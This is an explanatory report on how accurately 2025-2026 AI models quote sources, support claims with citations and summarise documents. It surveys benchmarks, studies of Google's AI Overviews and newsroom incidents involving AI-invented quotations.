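Claude Opus 5 wrote more than a thousand quotations, and all of them passed the check. If the quotations were independent, its true error rate under these conditions was probably below 0.3%. So the better models of 2026 can copy short passages almost perfectly, even though they still write them token by token. Three small models did much worse, and about a third of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini were not in the source in any acceptable form.

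The researchers acknowledge that these conditions were close to ideal. The text was clean, the answer was known to be in it, and the instructions required exact wording. GPT-5.4 did far worse in a small test on 10 interviews between parents and teachers in Traditional Chinese, reported in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026). Models had to list each parent's concerns and quote the parent's own words for each one. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's quotations and 41% of Gemini 3 Flash's appeared word for word in the transcript. Ignoring punctuation raised both to 59%. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95% on the same interviews.

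The paper attributes the differences to how each model interpreted the instruction to give a quotation. A model that can copy exactly may still tidy up the wording if it interprets "quote" loosely. This is probably more likely with speech than with a medical guideline, because people hesitate and repeat themselves when they talk. The two tests also differed in language and in what the models had to do, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the instruction alone.

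In *VetScore* (2026), six models answered veterinary questions with excerpts from their sources, and only 42% of the excerpts from Mistral Small 4 matched the source exactly. A model judge attributed most of the six models' mismatches to formatting or faithful paraphrase, and fewer to invention. Even a faithful paraphrase is an altered quotation when it is presented as an excerpt, and a reader who searches the page for it won't find it.

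There seems to be no large test of how accurately 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, quote sources in ordinary web-search answers. In these searches, a page may load only in part and nobody has asked for exact copying. The results on medical guidelines suggest that the best current models would quote more accurately than the chatbots of 2025, but they don't show by how much.

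### Guaranteeing the words

As early as 2022, DeepMind built a system that could not misquote. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called GopherCite to answer questions from Google results and to quote one of them as evidence. After a short round of training on good examples, about 75% of its quotations were perfect. To fix the rest, the researchers used special marks to show where a quotation began and ended, and between them the model could choose only tokens that continued a passage in the document. For example, if "The buses are" appeared in the document only before "fuller", the model could not continue that quotation with "crowded".

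The words GopherCite quotes are guaranteed to be in the document, but they may not support its answer. Human raters judged an answer good only if it was plausible and its quotation was enough to support it. GopherCite met both conditions for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When it could decline the third of questions it was least sure about, those figures rose to 90% and 80%. Tests on questions that invite popular misconceptions showed that it could support a false answer with a genuine quotation.

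Another approach is to train a model to quote more, without restricting what it writes. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) did this for models answering without access to documents. They had a model write several answers to each question, used software to measure how much of each answer matched Wikipedia word for word, and trained the model to prefer the closest matches. For a small Llama 2 model, the share of text that matched Wikipedia rose from 35% to 55%. Training also helps when a model has a document to quote from. In the test on parent-teacher interviews, it raised one model's rate of exact quotations from 25% to 81%. Neither method guarantees that a quotation is exact, so someone still has to check each one.

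The most practical way to guarantee that quoted words are the source's is to have software copy them. The developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with an early description of this idea, under the name "Deterministic Quoting". Anthropic now sells a version of it to developers. According to Anthropic's guide to the feature, *Citations*, the software first divides a document into sentences. As Claude writes its answer, it marks which sentences support which parts. The software then turns those marks into positions in the document and copies the text there. The position is an exact range of characters for plain text, which lets a developer highlight the passage for the reader, but only a range of pages for a PDF.

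A May 2026 version of the guide said citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. This means the excerpt is in the text that the software received, but not that Claude marked the right sentence, or marked one at all. The current guide says that when developers use the feature to extract data, some values may come back without a citation. The feature also can't cite scanned pages that contain no readable text. The guarantee covers only the attached excerpt, not any words that Claude puts in quotation marks in its answer.

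### Genuine words that mislead

None of these methods stops a model from choosing the wrong words to quote. Pell told the people of Port Ellery, "We think the lower fare helped, but we can't yet separate it from the new routes." A model restricted as GopherCite was could still quote her as saying that "the lower fare helped", because those words appear in the release in that order. Copying whole sentences would keep her "We think" and her doubt about the new routes, but if she had put the doubt in a separate sentence, the model could still have left it out.

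More often, a genuine quotation supports only part of the claim next to it. In the test on medical guidelines, 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims came with at least one genuine quotation, but a model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. In one case, Claude wrote that a woman should take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the 12th week.

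Most of the missing detail was in the text Claude had been given, but Claude had quoted too little of it. When the judge searched the rest of that text, the share of supported claims rose to 85%. GPT-5.4 misquoted slightly more often than Claude, yet its quotations fully supported 76% of its claims, so copying exactly and choosing good evidence seem to be separate skills. Zhang and colleagues also told the models that their quotations had to support every point in a claim. Most models improved somewhat, but a gap remained.

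### Invented quotations in print

Journalists who use these tools have published quotations that nobody said. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about an AI agent that had apparently published an attack on an engineer, Scott Shambaugh. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Shambaugh pointed out he had never said the words the article attributed to him. Ars Technica withdrew the article two days after publishing it. In its *Editor's Note* (2026), the editor-in-chief said that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called publishing them a serious failure of the site's standards.

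The reporter, whom the site later dismissed, said he had been working with a fever. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes his statement that he had been trying out a tool built on Claude Code to "extract relevant verbatim source material". If that account is right, he wanted the tool to copy the source's exact words. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), says that ChatGPT was also involved.

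The Danish newspaper Berlingske had a similar case in May 2026, with an article about an expert report on protecting drinking water. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that the article contained invented quotations, passages and people. Berlingske blamed incorrect use of an AI tool and suspended the journalist. An outside consultant checked the journalist's other articles since the start of the year and found no more errors of that kind. The journalist returned to work in June.

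Extensive editing does not necessarily catch bad quotations. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes finding 26 quotations in his own book that did not hold up, after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list of AI mistakes in the news, which by July included cases at the New York Times (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). The list shows that such errors keep happening, but not how often, because nobody knows how many articles journalists write with the same tools without error.

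Asking another model to check quotations is less safe than looking them up. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations altered to point to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 caught 56% of these. When it missed one that included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page 92% of the time, so a plain text search would have caught most of these errors.

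## How often does the cited page support the claim attached to it?

Most links from current models open a real page on the right subject, but the page often doesn't support the sentence that cites it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write research reports, then paired each sentence with each page it cited. Software checked whether the link opened, and a model judge assessed whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. A page failed the last test if it contradicted the facts or omitted them, or if the judge was unsure.

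The table shows the results for the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
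| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Even the best model cited a page that didn't support its claim almost a quarter of the time. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5. The other three models, whose weights anyone can download, produced a usable cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

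The ranking of the three columns is probably right, but the support rates are less certain. The researchers work at PwC, a consultancy that makes none of these models. They reviewed between 50 and 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed with the judge. When the judge assessed a page's topic, it was given only the first 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words). The researchers don't say whether the same limit applied when it assessed support. If it did, a claim taken from further down a long page would have counted as unsupported.

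The main results may also come from only about 30 questions per model, although the paper gives the total as 130. It lists the percentage of questions for which each model produced a usable report, and some of those percentages, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions but possible with 30. Each report did contain dozens of citations, however.

Two of the scoring rules are strict. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, even if the model cited the page only for the last one. The judge also checks each link separately. Suppose a sentence gives Port Ellery's night ridership from the press release and its daytime ridership from an annual report, and links to both. Each page supports only half of the sentence, so both citations could fail, even though a reader who opened both pages could confirm all of it.

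### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls (actions such as running a search or opening a page) two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
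| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were on topic. The researchers conclude that the models find suitable pages but become less able to match each fact to its source as the number of pages grows.

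That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The paper gives no sample sizes, and its percentages are consistent with very small samples. The figures for two tool calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude, and Claude's figure for 150 calls could come from as few as 19. The actual samples may be multiples of these sizes, but if they were close to them, chance could explain most of Claude's decline, though GPT-5.4's is harder to attribute to chance.

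GPT-5.4's results also don't match those in the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. Its support rate there was 48%, higher than at any limit of 10 or more in this experiment.

The scoring rules alone could also produce a decline. A model that has read more pages can combine more of them in one sentence, so each page supports a smaller part of it. Judging each sentence against all its cited pages together would show how much of the decline comes from this, but the researchers didn't report such a test.

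### What search fixes and what it leaves

Search does make claims better supported, at least on some kinds of question. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this with 950 deliberately difficult questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Half of the research questions, for example, came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation.

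To save money, the researchers used 100 questions in each of the three subjects that called for citations and checked up to five claims per answer. Their judge opened the cited source, including PDFs, and searched for more evidence when necessary. A claim failed if its reference was wrong or didn't exist, or if the source didn't contain what the model attributed to it. For instance, one model wrote that the short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it says the answers should not change over time.

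The table shows failure rates for the two models tested both with and without search. GPT-5.2 ran in its "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering. In programming, the judge looked for invented software packages and functions and counted whole answers instead of claims.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
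| Research | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Law | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Programming | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

Search helped both models a great deal with research and medicine. In law it helped only Claude, and in programming only GPT-5.2.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted bad references separately from claims that misreported their sources. With search, bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Misreported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

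The difference between the models may partly come from what they cited. Claude cited more encyclopedias and similar sources, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have chosen better evidence but described it without reading all of it.

Two postgraduate students checked the judge on about 120 claims. The judge's decisions about content matched theirs 88% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 93% of the time. All the claims came from research questions, so the judge's reliability on law and medicine is less certain.

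Medical researchers had seen the same pattern in older models. The preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced a checking system, SourceCheckup. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, the system writes questions like those people ask on health forums, splits each response into statements and compares each statement with the sources given. Among models without web access, only 40% to 70% of the web addresses they gave were valid. A version of GPT-4 with search gave no invented addresses, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one statement that its sources didn't support.

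*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

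Those two figures also show that unsupported statements cluster in some responses. If they were spread at random, a response with five statements would have only a 17% chance of being fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's responses were. In the earlier version of the study, the judge agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

### Ten models and 761,495 citations

The largest study so far of whether cited pages support the claims attached to them is *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 400 questions that users had posted in each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects such as medicine, law, money and software. In March and April 2026, they put all 11,200 questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They asked the models to search but gave no instructions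 on how to cite. The resulting dataset, CITETRACE, contains 761,495 citations that the researchers could check.

A model judge, GPT-4o mini, compared the cited text with the page and gave it one of five grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Counts as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page backs up every claim | No |
| Amplified | The answer leaves out an important qualification | No |
| Contradicted | The answer states a tentative claim as certain, or reverses it | No |
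| Misattributed | The page has only loosely related evidence | Yes |
| Fabricated | The page supports none of the claims | Yes |

By this standard, 30.6% of citations failed. Most of the failures were in the lowest grade, "fabricated", which made up 24.5% of all citations. That name is too strong, because some of these claims may only have the wrong link. The standard is also lenient in one respect, since the overstated claim that Port Ellery's one-dollar fare raised ridership would probably count as "contradicted" and so pass.

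The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. Larger models performed about as well as smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5 failed 42.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 13.1%. The researchers attribute 88% of the variation between models to which company made them, and suggest that the company's search system matters more than the model.

However, the researchers extracted the claims differently depending on the company. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took two sentences around each citation, which could include a sentence that the citation wasn't meant to support. Anthropic and Google mark the cited text themselves, so the researchers used their data. According to the paper, the data for Claude came from a field called "cited_text". In Anthropic's search tool, that field contains a short excerpt from the cited page, not Claude's own sentence.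 If the researchers used the excerpt as the claim, they compared each page Claude cited with the page's own text instead of with what Claude wrote.

The paper describes the extracted text as part of the answer, so it isn't clear what happened. Until the researchers clarify this, Claude's low failure rate in CITETRACE is not good evidence that it cites better than the others. Onweller and colleagues also ranked two Claude models highest, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better than GPT-5.2 in their test.

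Comparing models from the same company avoids this problem. Perplexity's reasoning model failed 18.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for its standard model. The reasoning model also gave half as many citations. The two xAI models differed by at most about 2 percentage points, so reasoning doesn't always help.

Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the pages, which covered 63% of the citations. Forums and social media sites blocked their software most often. The researchers argue that the missing pages make their failure rates too low. The missing pages clearly affect their separate estimate that 27.1% of citations came from an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog cited for medical advice. It is less obvious whether they make the rate of unsupported claims too low or too high, because nobody knows how well those pages matched the claims.

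Bad citations tended to cluster in the same answers, as they did with GPT-4o's medical answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 63% of its answers had at least one that failed the support test. The share would have been about 83% if failures had been independent. The paper also reports that up to 96% of answers contain a misleading citation, but that figure also counts unsuitable sources and sources whose purpose doesn't match the question.

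### Two studies of Google's AI Overviews

Google says that more than two billion people see its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 7,583 of them. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used Grok 4.1 Fast to compare each claim with the full text of all the pages the overview cited.

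About one claim in nine (11.0%) lacked support. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page contained the information. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. One overview said that the crewed Artemis II mission "orbits the Moon", while its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, which may be true, but none of its sources mentioned that site.

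The true rate of unsupported claims may be well below 11%, because the overviews often cited posts on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms, which the researchers did not read. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The researchers also wrongly counted some weather claims as unsupported, because Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the cited pages had often changed by the time they were saved. The researchers found support for only 48% of claims about climate and weather, compared with 95% of claims about health.

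The judge made few mistakes. Two people reviewed 100 of its decisions and found two errors, both on claims that it should not have passed. They agreed with all 60 of the failures in the sample. The software that split the overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts, so the 11% doesn't cover everything in the overviews.

The second study found three times as many unsupported claims. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested overviews on SimpleQA and found support for only 67% of claims in the newer ones. But Oumi compared claims with the short excerpts that Google's links highlight, not with whole pages. It would have counted a fact in the paragraph after the excerpt as unsupported, even though a reader who followed the link could easily find it.

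### Correct answers with poor evidence

Oumi also showed that answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. It tested Google's AI Overviews in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that lacked full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. By these figures, the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

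An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, but as fully supported only if its sources backed up everything in it. If a model gives the right date for an event and adds an unsourced detail about the weather that day, the answer is correct but not fully supported. Some of the 56% may therefore have had good evidence for the answer and poor evidence for something extra. Longer overviews would also lack full support more often.

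Oumi acknowledges that it doesn't know what text Gemini receives. The model may use parts of a page outside the highlighted excerpt, or pages that Google doesn't show. A change between October and February in how Google chooses excerpts could have made support appear to fall without any change in how well Gemini used its sources.

Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Its questions are unusual, since OpenAI selected ones that at least one model had answered incorrectly. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result on a smaller version of the test that Google has corrected. That answers the objection about errors, but not the one about real searches, because the corrected version uses the same kind of questions. Neither objection explains why support fell,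 since Oumi used the same questions in both rounds.

The objection about real searches matters more for estimates of how many people receive wrong answers. One example is the TechRepublic headline *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026). A figure like that comes from applying the error rate on deliberately tricky questions to ordinary searches, most of which are probably easier.

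Some of the wrong answers in Oumi's test linked to pages that contained the right answer. Google linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. It also linked to a tourism page about Goldsboro, North Carolina, but misidentified the river to the west of the town.

Other models give correct answers with poor references too. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on a 2024 exam for orthopaedic surgeons, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, including some attached to correct answers. In CITETRACE, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Claude cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all of its citations passed the support test. The models from Perplexity and Google cited marketing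 blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed the test.

AI companies' own error rates look much better than these support rates because they mostly measure whether answers are accurate. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 models had an error rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test with long answers about well-documented topics, even with browsing switched off. With search, GPT-5 in thinking mode answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and an earlier search version of GPT-4o answered 90%. Because about 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are probably wrong, a score of 95% is close to the maximum.

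Neither test measures whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. *HalluHard* did measure this, on harder questions, and the newer GPT-5.2 failed on 38% of its answers or claims even with search. Error rates of 1% for well-known facts and 38% for detailed claims with sources can both be right, but the second is more relevant to someone who plans to rely on the citations.

### Why the rates range from 11% to 61%

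The share of unsupported claims ranges from 11% in the larger study of AI Overviews to 61% for GPT-5 mini in the test by Onweller and colleagues. Differences between models explain only some of this range, because the same model can get very different results in different studies. The table shows how often claims passed each test. The *HalluHard* figures are averages for law, research and medicine, with search switched on.

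| Model | Onweller and colleagues | CITETRACE | *HalluHard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | not tested | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 88% | not tested with search |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 87% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | not tested | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 55% | not tested with search |

Much of the difference comes from how strict the test is. Onweller and colleagues failed a citation if the page left out any fact in the sentence, while Seo and colleagues failed it only if the page had no real evidence for the claim. This looser test alone would give every model a higher score in CITETRACE, although the possible error in extracting Claude's claims may have raised Claude's scores further.

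The measured support rate also depends on which pages count as evidence. Amani and colleagues found support for far more claims when they counted every page that the search returned, not just the link directly after the claim. The narrower test is more useful to a reader who clicks a link to check a sentence, while the broader one is better for judging whether the model made the claim up. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery compared each claim with all the cited pages, about eight per overview, which is closer to the broader test.

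The questions also differ in difficulty. More than half of the trending searches in that study were about sports, and many pages repeat the same scores and schedules. Onweller and colleagues gave their models research questions that required information from several sources, and Fan and colleagues chose obscure details. A model whose citations support nine out of ten claims about a recent game may do much worse on claims about a little-known paper.

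Some figures also count whole answers instead of claims. The EBU's 31%, for example, is the share of answers with sourcing problems, including missing links. Models used to judge whether a page supports a claim make errors too, which researchers can partly correct for by having people check a sample.

Because of these differences, no single support rate applies to all search-augmented models. The results most relevant to a detailed research report come from Onweller and colleagues and *HalluHard*, in which the leading models' claims failed about a quarter to three fifths of the time. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Results for successive models in 2025 and early 2026 were mixed, so there is little reason to assume that a newer model cites better.

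## How faithful are models' summaries of a document they have been given?

When a user supplies a document and asks for a summary, the model only has to report one text correctly. This avoids the many failures described so far that begin with the search, when a model finds a poor page or attaches a claim to the wrong one.

Unlike a quotation, a summary may leave out most of the source, compress the rest and change nearly every word, but it should not leave readers believing something the source doesn't say. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that a summary never has a single correct wording, so a test for exact matches would fail even a perfect summary.

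Suppose the drivers' union in Port Ellery published this sentence:

> Last winter, 60 night-bus drivers who napped before their shifts reported fewer near misses than 60 who did not, but the drivers who napped also worked shorter shifts.

Here are four possible summaries, from faithful to false.

| Summary | Compared with the source |
|---|---|
| Last winter, bus drivers who took a nap before night work reported fewer close calls, though their hours were also shorter. | Faithful: it leaves out the number of drivers but keeps the finding and the reason to doubt it |
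| Bus drivers who took a nap before night work last winter reported fewer close calls. | Dropped qualification: every word is correct, but readers will probably credit the naps |
| A nap before night work makes bus drivers safer. | Overgeneralised: one winter's result becomes a general truth, and a difference between two groups becomes a cause |
| Night-bus drivers who napped before their shifts reported more near misses than those who did not. | False: it reverses the finding |

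The false summary copies the most wording from the source, so a measure that counts shared words could score it above the faithful one. Malin and colleagues report that such measures remain popular even though they agree poorly with people's judgements of factual correctness.

A model might also add a detail that isn't in the document, such as that the naps lasted 20 minutes. It might change the time of an event, by writing that the transit authority has decided to keep the one-dollar fare when the decision isn't due until June. Or it might report an opinion as a fact, by writing that the lower fare helped when that was only Ruth Pell's opinion.

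### Conclusions that grow broader

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often models turn a limited finding into a general one. The study collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The sources came from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

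All ten models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries had one.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
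| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its versions produced summaries that differed significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts did, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that Claude's summaries are faithful.

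Some of the changes could matter to a patient. One abstract concluded that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which drops the time limit and adds a claim about safety. Other changes were much smaller. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

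The study's main rates give both kinds of change the same weight, and they may measure little more than tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the four older models, which they tested in eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that became broad equals the number that switched from past to present tense. The definitions would produce this match, because a statement about a whole category counts only if it is in the present tense. The rates therefore measure how often a summary went at least slightly beyond its source, not how often it would mislead a doctor. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording.

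They compared some of the models with *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. The experts' summaries of 100 articles were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together as for the experts. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, odds five times as high would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries had one, which is less than three times the experts' share.

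The gap varied widely, from about twice the experts' odds for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 times for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude. The human summaries were also an unusually strong baseline, because experts wrote them for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices might do worse, since they have more reason to hype a result.

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion. The researchers suggest a parallel with people told not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. The instruction may simply have changed the length or style of the summaries. The instruction also had the opposite effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the study tried only one wording, so it doesn't show that asking for accuracy usually backfires.

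Reducing the randomness of the models' word choice did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the least random setting than at a setting close to what ChatGPT is thought to use. Many chatbots don't let users adjust the randomness.

### Claims with no basis in the document

Models also add claims when their instructions forbid it. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and health insurers. Williams gave the models part of each trial's public registry entry, including its results, and told them to use only that information and to say when something was missing.

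One person scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six criteria, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for fully faithful. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55. That average means that between 45% and 73% of the 51 summaries received the lowest score on this criterion.

The models did better on statistical claims, such as whether a result was significant, with an average of 2.73. They did worse on a separate criterion, the accuracy of figures such as percentages and effect sizes, where their average of 2.29 was the second lowest. They scored 2.71 for balanced reporting of good and bad results.

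There was only one annotator, so nobody can tell how far another reader would have agreed. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since a trial's registry entry contains much less than the published article.

Williams also cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found far fewer errors. Clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences in medical summaries and judged 1.47% of them hallucinated. Of those errors, 44% were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. Part of the gap comes from counting sentences instead of summaries. But if errors were independent, only about 14% of ten-sentence summaries would contain one at that rate, still far below Williams's result. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the documents, the models and the strictness of the reviewers.

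Williams checked all 1,800 summaries with a small language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It did not detect the main problem, unsupported claims, and its scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's scores for them. Williams suggests that the checker misses additions that sound plausible and don't contradict the source. Giving the summarising models related research abstracts raised the checker's average score by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is weak evidence of whether the summaries improved, because the checker missed the unsupported claims.

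### What the leaderboards measure

Leaderboards cover more models than these studies because they use software to judge the answers. Google DeepMind runs one called FACTS Grounding, which *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced. Each model receives a document and a request, and has to write a long answer that is based on the document and follows the user's instructions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a new version with better model judges. The table shows the share of answers that passed, with a margin of error of 2 to 3 percentage points.

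| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36% |

Here too, some newer models did worse than older ones. GPT-5.1 scored 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's own models took three of the top four places, although the company keeps some questions private to stop developers from tailoring their models to the test.

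Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard for shorter summaries. The version it launched in November 2025 uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sports. Models must summarise each article in at most a fifth of its length, without using outside knowledge or making inferences. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 count as hallucinations. Refusals don't count as errors, but the leaderboard shows how often each model refused.

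Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, with 3.3% of its summaries flagged. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Rates were higher for long and complicated articles.

Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31% of answers in Google's test and about 14% of summaries in Vectara's. Length probably explains part of the gap, because both tests score each text as a whole and a longer text has more room for error. The tests also use different judges. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's researchers, examines the limits of automatic detectors, including the company's own, and introduces a new judge that is shown errors people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article. This judge agreed with people notably more often than existing methods did, so the older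 detectors probably misjudge a fair number of summaries.

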